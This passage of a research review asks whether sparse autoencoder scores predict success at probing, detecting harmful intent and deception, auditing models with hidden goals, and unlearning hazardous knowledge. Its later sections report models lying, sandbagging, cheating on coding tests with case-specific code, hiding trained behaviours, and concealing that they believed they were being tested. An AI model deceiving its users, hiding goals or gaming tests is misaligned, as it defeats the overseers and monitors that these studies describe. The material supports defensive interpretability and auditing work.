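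Their choice of layer 20 favoured the raw-activation methods, which worked best there, but they looked at test results when choosing SAEs, which slightly helped the SAE probes. Their own results suggest that SAEs with a higher L0 would have worked better than the ones they used for the shifted-data test (L0 of 114) and for repeating other tests on Llama 3.1 8B (L0 of 55).

### L0, width and newer designs

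Before the main tests, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Width made almost no difference, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better.

Part of the reason may be that these probes use only the last token. An SAE with an L0 of 20 has about 20 latents active there, so most of a 128-latent probe's inputs are zero. A low L0 also tends to make an SAE mix correlated concepts, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed with artificial data.

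When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran these probing tasks on their own SAEs, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 and fell on either side. At high L0, performance fell much less for JumpReLU SAEs than for BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Kantamneni and colleagues may have seen no peak because they didn't test L0s far above 200. The SAE for which they plot every task has an L0 of 193.

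Within one autoencoder design, reconstruction error generally falls as L0 rises. Probes also improve until L0 reaches about 200, but beyond that they get worse while error keeps falling, so lower error no longer predicts better detection. Someone who chose by error alone would pick the highest L0 available, which could be well above the best value for detection.

The link is even weaker across designs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEBench's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Probes built on newer architectures performed slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. With only eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. Publication date is also a rough stand-in for reconstruction, because Matryoshka, the newest of the eight,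 reconstructs less well than several older designs.

Kantamneni and Engels concluded in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may not be a good proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. That is sound advice for choosing between designs, but eight architectures are too few to show that reconstruction error and task performance are unrelated.

A high probing score can also come from a fault in the dataset. One latent sorted news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks, although its automatically generated description was about mathematical and programming notation. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the latent was detecting text length.

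### Pooling over tokens, and a weak baseline

Earlier work at Anthropic had been more encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). The latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on machine-written test prompts, but lost this advantage on prompts written by people. The researchers presented the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

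Kantamneni and colleagues tried max-pooling on a random sample of their own datasets:

| SAE probes | Raw-activation probes | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled over all tokens | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of last-token and pooled | Better of last-token and pooled | 8.7% |

Only the SAE probe could use the whole text in the second row, so the apparent ninefold improvement doesn't come from a fair comparison. Bricken and colleagues had avoided this problem by max-pooling the raw activations too. But a single entry of a raw activation rarely stands for one concept, so its highest value doesn't mean much, and max-pooling raw activations worked poorly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

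Their stronger baseline learns which tokens matter. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the activations on successive tokens, and q and v for two learned lists of weights. The probe's score is

a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + …

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are positive and add up to 1, and tokens with a larger x·q get a larger weight. In effect, the baseline uses q to pick out the relevant tokens and v to detect the concept in them. This baseline more than halved the SAE probes' win rate.

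The exact rates are uncertain. The paper mentions a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages would match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the second and third rows differ by only a few datasets.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the SAE's error, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the raw activations. They suspected the cause was shrinkage, which would leave a little of every concept in the error. Reconstruction error measures the size of the error, but not which concepts a classifier could detect from it.

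### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a single safety-relevant task, using probes to detect whether a user of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different datasets, and some prompts were disguised.

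The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on the validation data, but were distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they hadn't been trained on the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat conversations closed only about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data was no better.

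Automated interpretability scores didn't track this improvement. When the team reset some latents before fine-tuning, the scores sometimes fell below those of the original chat SAEs, yet detection still improved. The researchers suggest that the short fine-tuning run left the reset latents undertrained. That could lower the average score without harming the few latents the probe used.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, to see whether the information about harmful intent survived. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations:

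| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss in performance is too small to matter on familiar data, but for the original SAE it is 27 times as large out of distribution. If these figures are differences in AUC, like the team's other results, the out-of-distribution AUC falls from 0.999 to about 0.95. Researchers usually compute the standard scores on text like the SAE's training data, so the scores could easily fail to reflect damage that appears only on unfamiliar text.

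A near-perfect AUC doesn't make the linear probe ready for use either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset failed to carry over to another, a problem AUC can't reveal because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

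### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In the same March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. A team member later explained, in the exchange with Marks, that the probing result alone wouldn't have justified this. Other researchers' attempts at unlearning and steering had also failed, researchers had found faults such as feature absorption, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

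The team still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. But the team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, and advised researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on fixing the faults that limit SAEs in practice.

They offered several explanations for the failure on harmful intent. The concept might not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAE might be missing the necessary directions, or have learned them badly. It might also represent misleading cues just as well as real ones, so that training a sparse probe wouldn't favor the real ones. Better training might fix a missing or badly learned direction, but the experiment can't show which explanation is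 right.

### Is probing a fair test?

Marks's objection, that even a perfect SAE might not help sparse probes generalise, applies to both studies. A reader of Subhash and Josh's post gave a more specific version, suggesting that the model may not represent "this headline was on the front page" as a few directions at layer 20, or at any layer. A linear probe can still add up hundreds of weak clues, which a 16-latent probe can't do. Someone conceded in a reply that using the same layer for every task somewhat favours linear probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

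Tests on artificial data give a partial answer. In *SynthSAEBench*, every concept that the probes look for is one of the features used to build the data, so a poor choice of concepts can't explain why an SAE does badly. Linear probes still clearly beat the best SAEs. In most SAE designs, a latent's firing rule has the same form as a linear probe, so the latents could in principle have matched the probes. The gap therefore comes from what the SAEs learned.

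Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose or reject latents after reading about them. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried an automated version on three of the shifted tasks. They gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of eight latents, asked it to rank them by relevance, and dropped the low-ranked ones. AUC rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it, and fell on the third.

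Misleading descriptions may have contributed. When o1 ranked eight latents for detecting the phrase "living room", it put one described as being about laboratory equipment last. That latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the shifted data, though at 0.65 it was a weak detector.

Another reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a prompt. An SAE might correctly find the model's concept of "harmful" and still do poorly on a test based on people's labels, because people's concept is slightly different.

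A linear probe that beats an SAE may still generalise poorly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes toy data with more concepts than dimensions, where some pairs of concepts appear together only in the test. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on these new pairs, but sparse coding succeeded. Instead of using a fixed encoder, sparse coding searches for the best small set of features for each input separately.

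### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more helpful for checking the data. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They removed differences like this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that their classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

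Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels looked mislabelled, and a vote among three language models marked 25% of the dataset's labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was right more often than a 128-latent probe, which was right more often than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled sentences.

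Logistic regression could find such faults too, since its most confident disagreements with the grammar labels also exposed errors. In another dataset, the researchers used a punctuation latent to discover that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They reached the same conclusion by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE method considerably easier, because the tools for describing latents already existed. They also suspected that the probe method would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

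### Where SAE probes have done better

Bricken and colleagues tested classifiers on unfamiliar formats by translating their test prompts into other languages or encoding them. They reported an AUC of 0.96 for a classifier on SAE latents, against 0.90 for one on raw activations. In the shifted-data test by Kantamneni and colleagues, however, translation hurt SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues had trained their SAE on a mixture that was 90% biology text.

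The clearest practical success is in detecting personal data, as described in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and emails out of messages to its AI agents. The probes took their input from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and classified each token separately. Real personal data was too sensitive to train on, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and ran the final test on real ones.

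The SAE probes found more of the personal data than ordinary probes or attention probes, the type of baseline that had erased much of the SAEs' advantage in the earlier study. Their lead over ordinary probes was especially large on real messages. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use, but a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, matched them on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend because a company that already runs one can add more at almost no cost, but this is equally true of linear probes.

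Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, the task was to classify tokens instead of whole prompts, and its SAE was relatively narrow, with eight latents per activation dimension. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well, and the SAE probes had no advantage on English alone. Because these probes could use all the latents, their success doesn't show that any single latent represents a concept such as an address.

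Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese text. Oversampling biology text improved Anthropic's results on every test set except the human-written one, and chat data helped in the DeepMind test. How well an SAE's training text matches the task may therefore matter more for detection than a small difference in the standard scores, though no study has compared the two directly.

An SAE may also help when nobody has labelled examples of what to look for. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, used SAEs to flag unsafe text after training only on safe text. Their simpler method works like this:

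1. Run safe examples through the language model and the SAE, and group those with similar latent values into clusters.
2. Keep only the latents that fire most often across all the safe examples.
3. For a new text, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences between the text's latent values and the cluster's averages.
4. Flag the text if the total passes a threshold.

Across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the SAE method detected unsafe texts with an average AUC of 0.904. A standard statistical model of the raw activations reached 0.903, so the SAE added almost nothing over this model. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples averaged 0.986. The gap is wider in practice. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe texts, the SAE method caught 46% of unsafe texts on Llama 3 8B, and the linear probe caught 91%.

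When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of unfamiliar but harmless text to the test, the simpler SAE method's AUC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six models. Where the AUC was below 0.5, the method tended to rate harmless texts as more suspicious than unsafe ones. The researchers then adjusted the scoring within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. With this adjustment, a second version of the method, which learns separate latents for each cluster, reached an AUC of 0.976 to 0.990. It beat the labelled linear probe on all six models and the statistical model of raw activations on five.

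## Do the scores predict success at detecting deception and hidden goals?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an SAE's standard scores predict how well it detects deception or helps to uncover a hidden goal. The main studies of these tasks compared SAEs with other methods, but they didn't compare SAEs with different scores on the same model, so they don't show which SAE to choose.

The closest evidence comes from a different detection task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAEs for base and fine-tuned models to detect AI-written text. The base models' SAEs were far better detectors, even though the fine-tuned models' SAEs had, on average, much lower L0 and reconstruction error, which would normally count in their favor. However, the comparison changes the language model along with the SAE, so it may not show that the scores are poor predictors.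 For instance, fine-tuning might leave activations that are easier to reconstruct but contain less information about who wrote a text.

Detecting deception can mean monitoring or auditing. A monitor has to flag deceptive answers as they occur, with few misses and few false alarms. An auditor has to discover a goal or habit that a model conceals, and a single good clue may be enough, even if the tool that found it is unreliable.

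### Latents labelled as deception

The simplest way to build a monitor from an SAE is to search the descriptions of its latents for words like "deception" and watch whether those latents fire. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*. They gave each model a made-up transcript of a party game, told it that it was secretly the leader of one side, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. A model that told the truth would probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few times.

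DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at Gemma Scope latents while a Gemma 2 model lied. The latents described as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" usually did not fire. Only one expected latent, for "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. They don't report what share of lies each latent caught, or how often it fired on honest answers. The secrecy latent may simply respond to a game about secret roles, in which case it would fire on truthful players too.

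A second experiment seems more encouraging. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information. They ignored the latents' labels and compared overall activation patterns when the model traded and when it refused. The patterns formed two visibly separate clusters, one for each behavior.

This is weak evidence about deception, because a model can trade illegally without lying to anyone. In an SAE whose latents had descriptions, the latents that differed most concerned topics such as securities regulation and trade execution code, so they could have been responding to the content of the prompts rather than to dishonesty. The researchers also searched about 65,000 latents for the largest differences and report no test on new responses.

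### Probes trained on examples of lying

A fairer test uses labelled examples, as the studies of harmful intent did. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples from the DolusChat dataset, which covers fabrication, omission and exaggeration. Some probes used Gemma 2 27B's raw activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, and others used the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. They then tested the probes on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors.

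The results for logistic regression were:

| Kind of lie | AUC, raw activations | AUC, SAE latents | Lies caught, raw activations | Lies caught, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a user about itself, such as whether it is an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
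| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so neither probe is usable on the last three kinds of lie. The SAE probe performed the same as the other probe or slightly worse throughout. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small gaps between the two may be due to chance.

The 93% in the first row looks impressive, but the researchers don't report false alarms. We can work out a minimum from the AUC, which is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Every lie above the alarm threshold outscores every honest answer below it. If h is the share of honest answers below the threshold, then

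AUC ≥ 0.93 × h

An AUC of 0.67 means that the raw-activation probe flagged at least 28% of honest answers. The same calculation gives at least 22% for the SAE probe. If higher scores always mean a higher chance of a lie, as they should in a good detector, both probes flagged more than half of the honest answers.

In the last row, both probes usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. On another model, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, the AUC of the raw-activation probe was 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the pattern a probe learns from ordinary lies reverses when a model denies having dangerous knowledge. They also think the difference between the synthetic training examples and the test prompts contributed.

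Both the raw activations and the SAE's latents contained the information needed to catch many of these lies. To estimate the best achievable result, the researchers asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive and trained a new probe on the activations at that point, using half of each test set for training and the other half for testing. In the order of the table, the AUCs were 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with raw activations and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with SAE latents. The SAE had therefore kept nearly all the information these probes could use. The bigger problem was that probes trained on one set of lies didn't work on others, and lower reconstruction error wouldn't fix that.

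Linear probes on raw activations have done much better elsewhere. Moustafa and colleagues report that probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), which also used a follow-up question about deception, separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on other data, its AUC on Gemma 2 27B was only 0.43 to 0.58.

A probe can also have a high overall AUC but fail on spontaneous deception, the kind that matters most. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for probes on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, tested on held-out DolusChat responses. Some of the deceptive responses came from models instructed to deceive, and others were spontaneous. The probes separated instructed deception from honesty almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous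 deception.

A probe that detects only instructed lies can still have a high overall AUC if most of the test lies are instructed. For example, if 88% of the lies are instructed and the probe ranks them all above the honest answers, but does no better than chance on the other 12%, the combined AUC is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94. That score is almost no evidence that the probe would catch a model that deceives of its own accord.

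### What a useful score would have to measure

The standard scores are computed on ordinary text, which contains plenty of writing about deception but few, if any, examples of the model deceiving its own user. A latent that tracked the model's own lies might rarely fire on this text and could count as dead, while a latent for swindlers in novels would fire often enough to get a clear description and a high automated interpretability score. This could explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues' latents did not fire, since their descriptions may be accurate for text about deception.

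Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 answers. Ten are lies, and 50 of the honest ones discuss fraud or spy novels. A latent that tracks discussion of deception might fire on 48 of those 50, on one of the lies, and on nothing else. It would miss 90% of the lies, and 48 of its 49 alarms would be false. The same latent could get a nearly perfect score on a test that mixes passages about deception with random text.

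A better test would keep the topic the same and change only whether the model is honest. Researchers could ask the same question with and without giving the model a reason to lie, and establish separately what the model believes. Liars' Bench already uses evidence of the model's beliefs to label lies. Researchers could then report the share of lies the latent detects at a threshold that wrongly flags, say, 1% of honest answers.

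A monitor also has to catch every kind of lie, which is hard to test. Sensitivity comes closest to measuring this, but Tian and colleagues measure it by having a language model imitate passages on which the latent already fires. If a deception latent never fires on lies of omission, the imitations probably won't include any. Feature absorption could cause this kind of gap, for example if a latent for financial fraud fired instead of the deception latent on all financial lies. To check for such gaps, researchers would have to choose the latent using some kinds of lie and test it on others.

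There may also be no single latent for deception. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly under normal conditions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the researchers added a statement of harmful intent.

The researchers traced this partly with latents from a crosscoder, which is related to the SAE. Latents for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer, and suppressing one refusal latent restored accuracy to 93%. The behaviour resembles the wrong answers to hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, but the researchers explained it in terms of harm and refusal, not deception. An SAE could represent such a mechanism accurately and still have no latent that detects lying in general.

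### Auditing models with hidden goals

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or behaviour, and another tries to discover it. In the best-known example, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found that a model secretly aimed to exploit flaws in its reward system. SAEs were among the available tools, but Marks later conceded that semantic search of the training data was competitive with them in this test. One model and four teams are also too few to measure how much any tool helps.

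In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version with 56 models and an AI investigator. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

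The SAE tool worked as follows:

1. Run the model on 50 general questions and record its activations at one layer.
2. At each token, list the 50 latents that fire most strongly, with their descriptions.
3. Have a language model discard latents about grammar and other low-level details, and tokens where the remaining latents don't share a theme.
4. Give the investigator the rest.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. SAEs helped little, whichever of the four methods was used to train the model. The best tools didn't use the model's internals. In one, a second language model wrote many different openings, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, without the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

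SAEs did help in one case. On one of several models biased against regulating AI, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone but 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, two of the best tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose this example from many models, so some of the improvement may be luck.

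In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One of the SAE latents that fired was about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An audit may therefore fail even when the latents are described accurately, so a high automated interpretability score wouldn't guarantee success.

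The result depends partly on how the researchers set up the SAE tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the three best tools scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone, so nearly all of their advantage came from a second model's help. The SAE tool had no such help. It always returned latents from the same 50 questions, so the investigator couldn't see which latents fired on its own prompts. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model and may have lacked latents for anything the extra training added. A better interface or an SAE trained on the altered model might improve the result, but AuditBench doesn't test either.

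*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors also face false alarms. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The team also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. Its linear probes for deception correctly flagged one of them, but also flagged harmless models because of the distracting habits. Using all its methods, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly before it was allowed to retrain them. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. They thought SAEs showed some promise, but found no strong evidence that the second team would have won with them.

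Auditors may not need an SAE to get readable units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's own neurons, chosen partly by reading automated descriptions of them. Their methods, which compare a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Like SAE latents, these neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Arguments for using SAEs in audits should now include a comparison with this method, which requires no training and has no reconstruction error.

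### Current practice at Anthropic

Anthropic has used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to check a model before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two language models together to reduce reconstruction error. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The description is already in words, whereas an SAE produces a list of latents that someone still has to label.

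During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where an AI agent had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

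Reconstruction error is the training target here too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately measured how informative the descriptions were and found that informativeness rose during training on three Claude models. This is encouraging for reconstruction as a training target, but it doesn't show that the tool with the lowest error would be the best for auditing.

Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6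 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that only read a model's text may therefore miss more problems, so it is more urgent to build monitors that examine activations.

Lindsey also sees a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, after incidents that included cyber exploits against real people and systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted. SAEs could still help, because a person can check each clue from an SAE before relying on it.

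## Do the scores predict success at unlearning?

In existing tests, the standard scores do a poor job of predicting how well an SAE works for unlearning. The evidence is thin, because most of it comes from one set of questions and one small language model. The biggest improvement so far came from choosing and using latents differently in SAEs that were already public.

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never trained on the unwanted material. Retraining it from scratch without that material would achieve this but is too expensive, so researchers use approximations. They measure how much of the knowledge is removed and how much the model's other abilities decline.

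### Clamping latents

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Their main method works like this:

1. Record how often each latent fires on text about the unwanted subject and on Wikipedia text.
2. Discard latents that fire too often on the Wikipedia text, for example on more than 1% of tokens.
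3. Of the rest, keep the 10 to 50 that fire most often on the unwanted subject.
4. While the model runs, set each of these latents to a fixed negative value, −c, whenever it fires. This is called clamping.

The test was WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Gemma 2B got 44% right, and guessing would give 25%, so many of its correct answers could have been luck. The researchers therefore kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B. Some of these still don't show knowledge, because the model got 39 of them right in every ordering without seeing the question, presumably by using clues in the answers.

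To measure side effects, they used questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also measured the rise in the model's loss on web text.

Setting latents to zero didn't work. If a latent with direction d fires at strength f, clamping it changes the activation x to

x − (f + c)d

Zeroing a latent, which means clamping it to −c with c = 0, removes only what that latent contributed. In a case study of one latent and one question, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99% after zeroing. It switched to a wrong answer when c reached about 18 to 20. If the latent fired at 5, clamping it to −20 would move the activation five times as far as zeroing would. A change that large can alter the answer even if other latents carry the same knowledge.

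Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard fine-tuning method. RMU changes the model's weights to distort its activations on the unwanted subject while keeping them close to the originals on other text. On Gemma 2 2B, clamping lowered WMDP-bio accuracy about as much as RMU did. Clamping caused more wrong answers on the unrelated questions, but it seemed to raise the loss on web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAE training or the way they used the latents would have to change substantially.

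They also checked whether the latents' directions mattered. Whenever a chosen latent fired, they clamped a random latent instead. This made unlearning much worse on Gemma 2 2B but made no difference on Gemma 2B. On Gemma 2B, the SAE may have served only as a detector, and a large disturbance in any direction may have caused the wrong answers.

### SAEBench's score and the standard scores

Karvonen and colleagues turned this method into one of SAEBench's eight measures. For each SAE they try 16 settings, which combine two limits on how often a latent may fire in ordinary text, two numbers of latents to clamp (10 or 20) and four clamping strengths. They keep only the settings that leave accuracy on the MMLU questions above 99%, and take the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among them. *AbsTopK* (2025), which uses the test to evaluate a new SAE design, subtracts this accuracy from 1 so that higher is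 better. An SAE that changes nothing then scores 0, and one that reduces the model to guessing scores 0.75.

The results give little reason to choose an SAE by its loss recovered:

- ReLU SAEs were the worst of the seven architectures on loss recovered, but performed comparably to the others at unlearning.
- Unlearning wasn't one of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best.
- Wider Gemma Scope SAEs had better loss recovered, but at the latest layer tested in each model, the unlearning score stayed near zero at every width. Earlier layers worked best.

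Ghosh and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied the amount of training data. The loss recovered changed little, while the unlearning score varied widely with the amount of data, the architecture and the sparsity. They call unlearning the SAEBench measure most sensitive to configuration.

Reconstruction may matter so little because the formula for clamping contains the clamped latent's direction and the strength at which it fires, but not the SAE's reconstruction of the whole activation. Farrell and colleagues report that replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with a Gemma Scope SAE's reconstructions raised the chat model's loss by 0.89, a large increase. Clamping avoids most of that damage if it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. An SAE could therefore reconstruct activations badly overall and still have ten latents that suit the task.

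L0 is more directly connected to unlearning, because the method discards latents that fire often. With about 16,000 latents, the average firing rate is 0.4% at an L0 of 59 and 6% at an L0 of 1,000. SAEBench's looser limit is 1%, so at a high L0 many of the best latents for a subject may be discarded, even though SAEs with more active latents usually reconstruct better. A different rule for choosing latents might avoid this problem.

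These results come from a narrow test. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B knew enough to be tested on only one of the existing sets of unlearning questions. The score depends on at most 20 latents, all chosen for biology, so an SAE that does well on it might do badly on another subject.

The 99% rule also makes the score fragile, because one question could decide whether an SAE's strongest setting is used. With 300 MMLU questions, as in Farrell and colleagues' test of Gemma 2 2B, a setting needs 298 correct answers to count. Chanin's audit of SAEBench left out unlearning, so nobody knows how much the score varies by chance. Some of the variation Ghosh and colleagues saw may be noise, and the similar results for ReLU SAEs may partly reflect a test too crude to separate the architectures.

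### A better SAE or a better method?

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, beat RMU without training a new SAE. They used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Farrell and colleagues used, but changed two things.

The first was the choice of latents. For each latent, they averaged the square of its firing strength separately over the unwanted text and over ordinary text. For biosecurity, they kept the 5% of latents with the highest ratio of the first average to the second, then took the 20 strongest on the unwanted text. For cybersecurity, they kept the top 10% and took 30. Squaring gives more weight to latents that fire strongly, whereas Farrell and colleagues had counted only how often each latent fired.

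The second change was a gate. The method first calculates the share of the input's tokens on which at least one of the chosen latents fires, and it clamps only if this share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts.

The gate helps because the chosen latents sometimes fire on harmless questions. Suppose they fire on 1% of the tokens in such questions, independently from token to token. In a 100-token question, the original method would interfere at least once about 63% of the time. A gate that required the latents to fire on more than 5% of tokens would open on only about one such question in 2,000.

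The table shows accuracy on questions that the original model always got right. Each method used the settings that lowered this accuracy most while keeping at least 99% of accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions.

| Method | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping without a gate, as in Farrell and colleagues | 59% | 53% |
| RMU | 50% | 88% |
| Muhamed and colleagues' method | 30% | 27% |

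The new method brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. On cybersecurity, even clamping without a gate beat RMU easily. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RMU did worse because there was too little cybersecurity text to train on. The fine-tuning methods in the comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show that SAEs beat the best fine-tuning available now.

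Both changes helped when tested separately. Without the gate, the new way of choosing latents lowered biosecurity accuracy by 8% on average compared with the old way. Adding the gate kept MMLU accuracy above 99% at clamping strengths that otherwise reduced it. Muhamed and colleagues left the effects of SAE width and training to future work.

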